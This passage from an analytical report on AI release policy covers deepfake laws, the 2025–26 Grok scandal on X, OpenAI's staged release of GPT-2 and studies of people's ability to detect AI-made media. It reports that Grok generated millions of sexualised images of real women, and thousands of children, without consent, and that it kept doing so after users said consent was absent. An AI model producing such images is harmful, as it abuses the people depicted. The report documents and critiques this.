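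| South Korea | Crime since 2020 | Crime since 2020 if meant for distribution, and in all cases since 2024 | Regulator can seek removal |
| Australia (federal law) | Crime since 2024 | No separate offence | Regulator can order removal within 24 hours, since 2022 |

A 2024 EU directive requires member states to outlaw the sharing of sexual deepfakes, but gives them until June 2027 to do it.

On paper, the British rules for platforms go furthest, because they apply even before a victim complains. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform has to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Ofcom has been phasing in its detailed expectations, and in September it warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures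 against intimate images and deepfakes in place (Ofcom, 2026).

People who make deepfakes keep track of these differences. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities where they trade advice, quotes a 4chan user who thought in August 2025 that fakes of celebrities were still legal in Britain and that British users were "safe for now". Sharing them had been a crime for more than a year, but making them in private was not yet an offence because ministers had not brought into force a ban that Parliament passed that June.

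### Grok

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter pictures by asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Interest surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

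#### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times analysed 525,000 of the images. One AI model picked out those that contained women, another judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The team conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of all Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, December 29 to January 8. It classed 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised. It then scaled this up to the 4.6 million images reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* (The Decoder), which gave about 3 million. This count was broader because it included men and children. The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated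 a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about people's ages could add to that uncertainty.

Neither estimate counts victims. The centre's definition included people in swimwear, and its report did not give the number of images made without the consent of the person shown, as SpaceDaily pointed out. Some users were editing pictures of themselves. Even if only a tenth of the Times's 1.8 million images were non-consensual, that would be 180,000 in nine days, compared with the 43,000 videos MrDeepfakes hosted at the height of its popularity in 2023. This compares only scale, because the videos were generally more explicit.

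#### How X and the regulators responded

The first reaction came within days. On January 3, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reported that Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to respond. On January 8, X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok soon afterwards, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. By January 15, X had announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

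Two weeks is quick by the standards of deepfake law, but users had made most of the images by then. On January 15 anyone could still view 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. When X removed a post, the picture often remained available at its own web address.

X's restrictions also left out Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate service because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of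 private generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. In the United States, an FTC commissioner told CyberScoop in March that the agency couldn't enforce the Take It Down Act until it started receiving complaints in May.

The problem continued after the scandal. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images after users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit content still on the service. Ofcom had made no finding against X by October 14, nine months after opening its case. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about children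 seeing pornography after X tightened its age checks, to concentrate on illegal content.

Advocates of iterative deployment expect developers to learn from how people use their products, and xAI did tighten its controls. But a few test requests before launch would have revealed the same fault. Undressing apps had been notorious since 2019, so the release gave society little new information about the danger. It mainly gave millions of people an easy way to abuse strangers on a platform where the victims' friends and colleagues would see the images.

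### Enforcement since May 2026

Most large platforms met the American deadline, at least formally. Indicator checked 16 of them between May 12 and May 19 and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all except Apple's App Store. The forms were not always easy to find. Bluesky, for instance, required people to log in and look under "Adult content".

A form is useful only if the platform acts on it, and an earlier experiment suggests that legal liability makes a large difference. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes how a team including University of Michigan researchers posted 50 AI-made nudes on X and reported them. Within about a day, X removed all 25 reported as copyright violations. After three weeks, it had removed none of the 25 reported under its own policy on non-consensual nudity. American copyright law made X liable if it ignored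 a complaint, while the nudity policy was voluntary. The Take It Down Act gives victims of deepfakes a legal claim of similar force, which is good reason to expect faster removal. However, the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, and without these figures outsiders can't tell how well it works.

The FTC began by warning 12 "nudify" websites that they faced penalties, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The campaign group NCOSE reported in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the authorities had also seized web domains under the Act for the first time.

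Criminal cases have produced long sentences. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years in September 2026. He had sent women threats and AI-made sexual images of themselves, and had posted images of boys from his community on a site for child abuse material (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act's maximum is far lower than 15 years, so most of his sentence must be for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking. Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes, so the federal offence filled a gap. In Georgia, a man who stocked drink machines in schools received 40 years for AI-made abuse images of more than 150 victims (Croft, 2026, *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*). Prosecutors there charged him with sexual exploitation of children.

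Banning the tools themselves is harder. Minnesota passed a ban, and in July xAI sued to block it, arguing that it violates free speech. Even Techdirt, which said that undressing apps deserved to be shunned, thought the law was far too broad.

#### Whether the abuse has fallen

The best evidence on trends predates the removal duty. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, and MrDeepfakes shut down a week later, after a service provider dropped it. They tracked weekly posts on 4chan and two other forums until the end of September. To predict what would have happened without the two events, they built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections whose activity had matched that section's before April.

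Posting rose above the prediction on all three forums. One forum's deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more new or returning contributors. The AI section of another received about 103 more posts, and 4chan's board for sexual requests about 3,300 more. As a check, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each unaffected section. In the first forum, none of the other 26 sections showed as large a break, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. The result for 4chan is weaker because there were only ten sections to compare, so the p-value could not go below 0.1.

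The study shows that a new federal crime and the loss of a leading website did not produce a visible fall in posting on these forums. It doesn't prove that the law or the shutdown caused the increase. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before either event. AI image tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would have increased posting in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornography used as the control.

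The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made videos of child sexual abuse also rose, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Surveys of how many people have been victims use different questions and age groups, so they can't yet show a trend. *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (Reddick, Rohol and Currier Stoffel, 2025) reports a 2017 survey in which one in 12 American social media users had had intimate images shared without consent, but that was before deepfakes. In a ten-country survey in 2023, 2.2 per cent of adults said they had been victims of synthetic sexual images. In a 2025 American survey by the child protection group Thorn, about 6 per cent of people aged 13 to 20 said the same.

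### Who waited longest for protection

Children were among the last to benefit, although nobody disputed that they needed protection. Laws against child abuse material already covered many images of real children, but prosecuting an offender doesn't remove the image from a classmate's phone. UNICEF and its partners estimated in early 2026 that people had made sexual deepfakes of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries over the previous year.

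Women outside public life had less help than celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that 86 per cent of a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board were requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of these seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Few of these women could expect a platform to block searches for their names, and many may never learn that the images exist. Removal requests also cannot reach pictures shared in private groups or disappearing messages.

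Protection also depended on location. In January 2026, X said Grok would stop editing images to undress real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). When a company applies a safeguard only where the law bans the abuse, people elsewhere remain unprotected, even though the company could switch it on everywhere.

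### The dates, and what visible harm achieved

| Date | Sexual deepfakes in general | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Public availability | January 2018, with free face-swapping software | Late December 2025 |
| First documented harm | December 2017 | Late December 2025 |
| First dedicated defence | February 2018, when Reddit banned the forum; July 2019 for the first US state law | January 8, 2026, when X restricted the feature to paying users |
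| Defence reaching most of those exposed | Not yet; May 2026 at the earliest in the United States | Mid-January 2026 on X itself, but not on Grok's app or website |
| Measured fall in harm | None found | After January 8, 2026, by the number of images Grok posted on X |

The response lag was only two months if Reddit's ban counts, but the ban moved the trade elsewhere. Americans got a national right to have the images removed almost eight and a half years after the first victims were reported. The coverage lag has not yet ended in most of the world.

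The best argument for exposure in this case is that visible harm produced laws after years of counts and warnings had achieved less. Berry's ordeal led directly to the Take It Down Act, and South Korea widened its ban within weeks of the Telegram scandal. During the Grok episode, British ministers said they would bring the ban on making sexual deepfakes into force, and the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act a second time.

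Yet the harm was already visible by 2020, when Sensity counted more than 100,000 women in fake nudes on Telegram. Legislators acted when a victim was famous or was a child whose parents could reach a senator, and a larger number of victims did not by itself make them act faster. Virginia amended its law early, which shows that a legislature could act without waiting for a disaster.

An anonymous hobbyist made the first deepfakes with widely available tools, so no company could have prevented them by holding back. Stability AI and xAI, however, could have held back. If xAI had blocked sexualised edits of real people before launch, Britain might have brought its ban into force somewhat later, but Parliament had already passed it. That modest gain came with harm to the people shown in perhaps millions of images, including thousands of children.

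## The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried a more cautious approach three years before Stable Diffusion. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version. It released three larger ones over the next nine months. This was the first deliberate test of staged release for a language model, and OpenAI documented it well. But hardly any of the misuse OpenAI feared came to light, so the case provides more evidence about how developers prepare for harm than about how a society copes with it.

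### Why OpenAI held the model back

GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. On subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use language models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and fakes, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It knew that other researchers could build something similar, but thought its decision would limit how many did so at first. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, OpenAI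 hoped to gain time for testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society adapt.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. At first it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
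| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August 20 | 774 million | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A better detector and a description of the model's known biases |

OpenAI originally reported the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters. It released the weights of all four models, so it could withhold the next size but could not take back the ones it had already released.

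### Tests by OpenAI and its partners

OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research groups before it released them to the public. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people found the model's news articles credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of people in one group did, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the unedited output was probably less convincing.

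A later Cornell survey compared three sizes of GPT-2. Readers rated the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale, giving the 355-million-parameter model 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. Judging by these scores, holding it back probably offered little protection by then, because anyone could already download a model that was almost as convincing.

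Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 by training it further on their own writings. The researchers produced versions that wrote propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. This showed that such misuse was possible, but OpenAI had no evidence that any extremist group had tried it.

OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse. By November it had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but it had found no code or instructions for either, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

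In a demonstration outside the partnership, Harvard student Max Weiss used GPT-2 in October 2019 to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. He submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments, and then withdrew them. OpenAI had not yet released the largest version of GPT-2.

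### Detecting machine-written text

A text generator chooses each word from candidates with different probabilities. Users often restrict it to the most likely candidates, which makes the text more coherent but also more predictable than human writing. A detector can look for that predictability. Researchers at Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab used the smallest GPT-2 model to build GLTR, a tool that colours each word by how likely GPT-2 would have been to choose it.

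OpenAI's first detector, in May, used the frequency of words and word pairs. It was 88 per cent accurate on text from the smallest model but 74 per cent on text from the largest. For the final release, OpenAI trained a separate language model to distinguish GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages, and it caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. The detection rate depended heavily on how the user had set GPT-2 to choose words. OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew.

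Even 95 per cent was too low, because OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and 1 per cent of them are machine-written. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about 84 per cent of its flags would be wrong. If both error rates fell to 0.1 per cent, about 9 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

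More capable models made AI-written text harder to detect. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a replacement for the company's older detector on January 31, two months after ChatGPT's launch. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the new classifier recognised 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. At those rates, if half of the texts someone checked were AI-written, about 74 per cent of the flagged texts would be AI-written. If only a tenth were, the figure would fall to 24 per cent. Yet OpenAI considered the classifier significantly more reliable than its older detector on text from recent models.

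OpenAI warned people, including teachers, not to rely on the classifier as their main evidence. It withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, less than six months after launch, because of its low accuracy. Detection, the main technical defence from the GPT-2 release, had failed to keep up with later models.

### How soon others caught up

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some also chose to withhold their models. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His model also turned out to be weaker than he had thought. The AI company Hugging Face kept its large model private, as did the University of Washington and Allen Institute team behind Grover, a system that wrote and detected fake news. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3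 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest GPT-2.

This informal restraint ended on August 22, two days after OpenAI's third release, with the publication of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy by Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen. The two recent Brown University graduates had trained it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. The adaptation buffer, to use Toner's term, had lasted 189 days. OpenAI held back its own largest version for another 75 days, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

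The buffer might have been longer if OpenAI had said less in February. In its paper, OpenAI told other laboratories that training a larger version of an existing system on more text would produce a big improvement. A public warning to defenders can also help anyone who wants to copy the capability.

### What the delay produced

Besides the detectors, the nine months produced research on misuse, a standard agreement for sharing unreleased models, and a discussion of publication rules with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. Little of this depended on releasing the largest model to the public. In May, six months before that release, OpenAI published about 250,000 output samples for each model and setting, including the largest model, so outsiders could test detectors without being able to generate new text. GLTR is better evidence for public release because its makers needed a working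 model, but the smallest model was enough.

The idea of controlling access outlasted the detectors. Shevlane concluded in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, that attempts to change how researchers shared their work had some minor successes but made slow progress. Many researchers resisted because their field expected them to publish code and models promptly. Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that staged release also depends on preventing leaks. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only through its own servers, but the model's parameters leaked twelve days later.

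OpenAI stopped offering its best models for download. When it introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it ran the model on its own servers and gave access to a limited group, which let it see how people used the system. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it worried about long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations of its rules.

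OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have. This supports the claim that developers learn from release, but many of the lessons came while OpenAI still restricted access with a waiting list. They therefore support giving some people supervised access to a model before everyone can use it. The surprises also make the lack of known GPT-2 misuse less reassuring, though GPT-3 was much more capable and may simply have been more useful to spammers.

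### The dispute over the lesson

AI researchers disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI had taken a sensible precaution or staged a publicity stunt. The suspicion of a stunt was understandable, since OpenAI had let selected journalists try a demonstration while most researchers could not test the full model. Supporters of releasing the full model compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had made it easier to fake pictures. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fakes had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The episode could have been both good publicity and a useful rehearsal. Hugging Face and the Grover team adopted similar approaches, although others cooperated for only about six months.

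The argument resumed in March 2025, when OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" with GPT-2 to having once expected a sudden leap to AGI. Mowshowitz quoted a harsher wording, apparently from an earlier version of the statement, in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting history. He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He denied that OpenAI's caution had anything to do with expecting a sudden leap. He feared that OpenAI was setting a standard under which it would keep releasing models unless critics had overwhelming evidence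 of imminent danger.

The 2019 announcement supports Brundage's account of the motive. In it, OpenAI said it was withholding the model because of the risk of deceptive, biased and abusive text, and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. Brundage is also right about what happened, although in February OpenAI had not committed to releasing the larger versions.

Mowshowitz agreed that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and argued that iterative deployment lets a developer test a theory while it can still switch the system off. That is a good argument for running a model on a company's own servers, but it does not apply to GPT-2, because OpenAI could not switch off copies that people had downloaded.

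Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a more self-critical lesson. In *GPT2, Five Years On*, a retrospective quoted by Willison, he wrote that it is hard to predict the timing, scale and severity of AI risks, and that this is "a big problem" for anyone using imagined risks to justify policy now. He still favoured a 2019 recommendation that governments track what AI systems can do, and thought this tracking would help however fast the technology advanced.

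### Judging a precaution when little goes wrong

The low level of known misuse does not prove that the delay worked. If the delay had been preventing serious harm, misuse should have become more visible after November 2019, when anyone could run the largest model. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that some misuse could have gone unnoticed, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much use to criminals who could already write or copy text easily.

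OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full model looks reasonable, even though its forecast was poor. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use the model, and OpenAI could not have undone a mistaken release. Waiting did little harm, since researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime.

The small steps between versions of GPT-2 were also limited preparation for GPT-3. Each version of GPT-2 had two to three times as many parameters as the one before, whereas GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced seven months after the final version of GPT-2, had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many as that version. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time.

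| Date | GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Public availability | February 14, 2019, for the smallest version; August 22 for an outside copy of the largest; November 5 for OpenAI's own |
| First documented harm | None found; Weiss's demonstration was in October 2019 |
| First dedicated defence | Spring 2019, with the first detectors |
| Defence reaching most of those exposed | Never |
| Measured fall in harm | None, because nobody had measured any harm |

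The first detectors appeared before anyone had documented a victim, so people did not have to wait for harm before preparing. But neither lag can be measured here, because the response lag has no starting point and the coverage lag never ended. Newer models overtook the detectors before most readers had any protection.

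## Whether people learn to recognise AI-made content

Software detectors became less effective as text generators improved after GPT-2. People might do better, because those who see a lot of AI-made material could learn to spot its telltale signs. This is the most direct form of the argument for public release. Recognising AI-made material is one possible defence against many harms, so only one of the five dates applies, the date when the defence protects most of the people exposed.

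People who use chatbots heavily for writing seem to learn from exposure to recognise AI-made content. There is little evidence that the wider public has learned to do so, especially with images, video and voices, and exposure may be making people more suspicious of real material.

### Frequent users and AI-written text

The best evidence for learning comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid nine freelancers, all native English speakers, to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from American publications such as National Geographic and the Wall Street Journal. An AI model wrote the other half, matching each original's title, subtitle and approximate length. The freelancers labelled each article as human or AI and explained why, but nobody told them which answers were right.

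Five of the nine participants frequently used chatbots for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. In the first round of 60 articles, they caught 92.7 per cent of those written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the human ones. The other four never used chatbots, or used them only for other purposes. They caught 56.7 per cent of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.4.

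The five frequent users then judged another 240 articles, some by other models and some that the researchers had tried to disguise. For the hardest round, the researchers asked the five which clues they looked for and then told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid them. A majority vote of the five was right about all 60 articles in that round and made only one mistake across all 300 articles. Pangram, a commercial product, was the only automatic detector in the study that did as well.

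The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations, citing words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36 per cent, including the chatbots' habit of listing exactly three things. They also noticed quotations in which every expert sounded alike. One frequent user paid attention to names, and well over half of the articles by GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet included an Emily or a Sarah. The less experienced freelancers wrongly treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than a model, but the models wrote more grammatically.

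People could plausibly pick up these clues by reading a lot of chatbot prose, but the five are a poor guide to the general public. Russell and colleagues found one freelancer who did extremely well and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who edit for a living may read more closely than most, whether or not they use chatbots. Since the unsuccessful group included people who used chatbots for things other than writing, casual use may teach people little about recognising AI prose.

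The near-perfect record was also that of the group as a whole. One of the five members took informal language as a sign of a human author, and caught only 17 per cent of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. The models all date from 2024, so some of the clues may no longer work.

Other research on text is less encouraging. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) concludes from earlier work that seeing more of the mixed human and AI writing online does not help people detect AI text, and may make it seem more human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes and judged its text to be human 77 per cent of the time.

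### Images, video and voices

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time in a test with equal numbers of real and fake items.

| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
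| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50 per cent, so none of the averages is clearly better than chance. The intervals are wide partly because results depend heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on deliberately difficult pictures, and they averaged 54 per cent. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people on portraits from two generators available in July 2025, and they averaged 85 per cent.

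Kim and Kim also found some evidence that people learn from exposure. People who reported more exposure to AI scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.25 among those who took the test on a phone and 0.13 among those on a computer. Even the larger correlation means exposure accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's rankings. Age mattered more. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between ages 20 and 60. Participants chose to take an online quiz, which probably attracted people who were good at it. Kim and Kim caution that their results do not show that people have improved, because they tested each person only once.

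Videos from newer generators are harder to recognise. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of one person speaking. The volunteers correctly identified as AI-made 52.6 per cent of clips from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent in two other collections, which mainly contain swapped faces and reanimated heads.

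The volunteers did somewhat better than guessing, because they flagged 52.6 per cent of the fakes but only 24 per cent of the genuine clips. LTX 2.3 was the generator whose clips were hardest to detect. When it had animated a clip from a real video frame, the volunteers flagged 25.2 per cent, almost the same rate as for genuine footage, so they could not tell the two apart.

Newer AI-made clips were not always harder to recognise. The volunteers identified about 76 per cent of clips from Grok Imagine, released in January 2026, but only 48 per cent of those from a face-swapping collection published in 2020. Viewers also have no reliable rule to learn. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people recognised 79 per cent of clips that a generator had animated from a picture but 43 per cent of those it had made from text alone. But when Shykula and colleagues tested three generators both ways, picture-based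 clips from two of them were harder to recognise than text-based ones.

Cloned voices may be a greater danger to the people most at risk of fraud. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants in one study mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. A family member who gets a distressed phone call has less time to think than a volunteer in an experiment, and no warning that the voice may be fake.

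### Whether people have improved over time

No known study has repeated the same test with the same people, or with comparable groups, over several years of public access to AI, so there is no direct evidence on whether exposure has made the public better at recognising fakes. Over a shorter period, Pavão found limited improvement when people repeated a test.

The nearest thing to a long-term record comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge whether pictures and videos are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied about a year of its posts, starting in May 2025. In some, the poster already knew the answer and was challenging the others. The forum's collective verdict was right for 72 per cent of the 285 such posts that Elmas could check. The forum wrongly judged 55 of 166 real items to be AI-made and missed 24 of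 119 AI-made items.

Members became more suspicious of both real and AI-made items during that year. The odds that the forum would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16 per cent a month. The odds that it would catch an AI item rose by about 14 per cent a month, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy showed no significant trend. Generators were improving at the same time, so steady accuracy could reflect some learning. But the members were enthusiasts who chose to practise, and they could later see the right answer to 37 per cent of the challenges. If they mainly just said "AI" more often, people who scroll past pictures and never learn the answer probably did no better.

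### The cost of suspicion

In most experiments, people see roughly equal numbers of real and fake items. When fakes are rarer, false alarms become a much bigger problem, as they did for the GPT-2 detector.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 items a person sees are fake, and that the person judges 60 per cent of each kind correctly. They flag 30 of the 50 fakes, but also 380 of the 950 real items, so only about 7 per cent of what they flag is fake (30/410). They make 400 mistakes, whereas someone who believed everything would make 50. A reader as accurate as the frequent chatbot users in their first round would flag about 46 fakes and 31 real items, so about 60 per cent of the flags would be right. A missed fake can do far more harm than a false alarm, for instance when it is a fraudulent payment request, but habitually doubting everything is also harmful.

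In 2020, researchers at Loughborough University published an experiment on whether a fake video leaves viewers unsure what is true. They showed 2,005 British adults BuzzFeed's fake video of Barack Obama appearing to insult Donald Trump. Some saw the full video, which reveals the impersonator, and others saw only a short clip. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. About 16 per cent said yes, and the clips fooled no more people than the full video did. But 35 to 37 per cent of those who saw a clip said they did not know, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who saw the full video.

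People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. The researchers concluded that deepfakes may do more damage by creating uncertainty than by deceiving people. But they estimated that the average effect on trust was only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and they had no comparison group that saw no deepfake. One short video seems to have little effect on trust, and the experiment could not measure the effect of seeing such videos for years.

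Knowing that AI content is common can change how people treat genuine work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

#### The liar's dividend

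Widespread doubt lets dishonest people dismiss true evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Some responses said it was hard to know what is true, while others tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

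Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician among voters from different parties. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing, according to *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, Williamson's summary for the research network EGAP. False denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

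The weak effect on video suggests that people still trusted recordings a good deal. But Schiff and colleagues published their work in 2024, before any of the seven generators in *DF26* came out. As people become more familiar with convincing fake video, they may become more likely to believe false denials of real recordings. If so, public exposure to fakes would weaken a useful form of evidence.

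#### Confidence without accuracy

People would be safer if they knew when they could not tell whether an image was AI-made. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which American adults rated their confidence in judging images. Those who had received no training rated their confidence at 68 out of 100 on average and caught 61 per cent of the fakes. Across all participants, confidence correlated only weakly with catching fakes (0.12). Kim and Kim found a stronger correlation among phone users (0.41), but the portraits in their study were much easier to judge.

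### Short training

Geissler and colleagues also compared five kinds of short training. They randomly assigned 1,200 people to one of these or to a control group, then asked them to judge ten fake images and five real ones. Two weeks later, participants judged a different set.

| Training | Fakes recognised at once | Fakes recognised after two weeks | Real images recognised at once |
|---|---|---|---|
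| None | 61.3% | 63.5% | 84.0% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| Game of finding errors | 65.7% | 61.5% | 81.4% |
| Explanation of how generators work | 64.5% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 63.6% | 84.3% |

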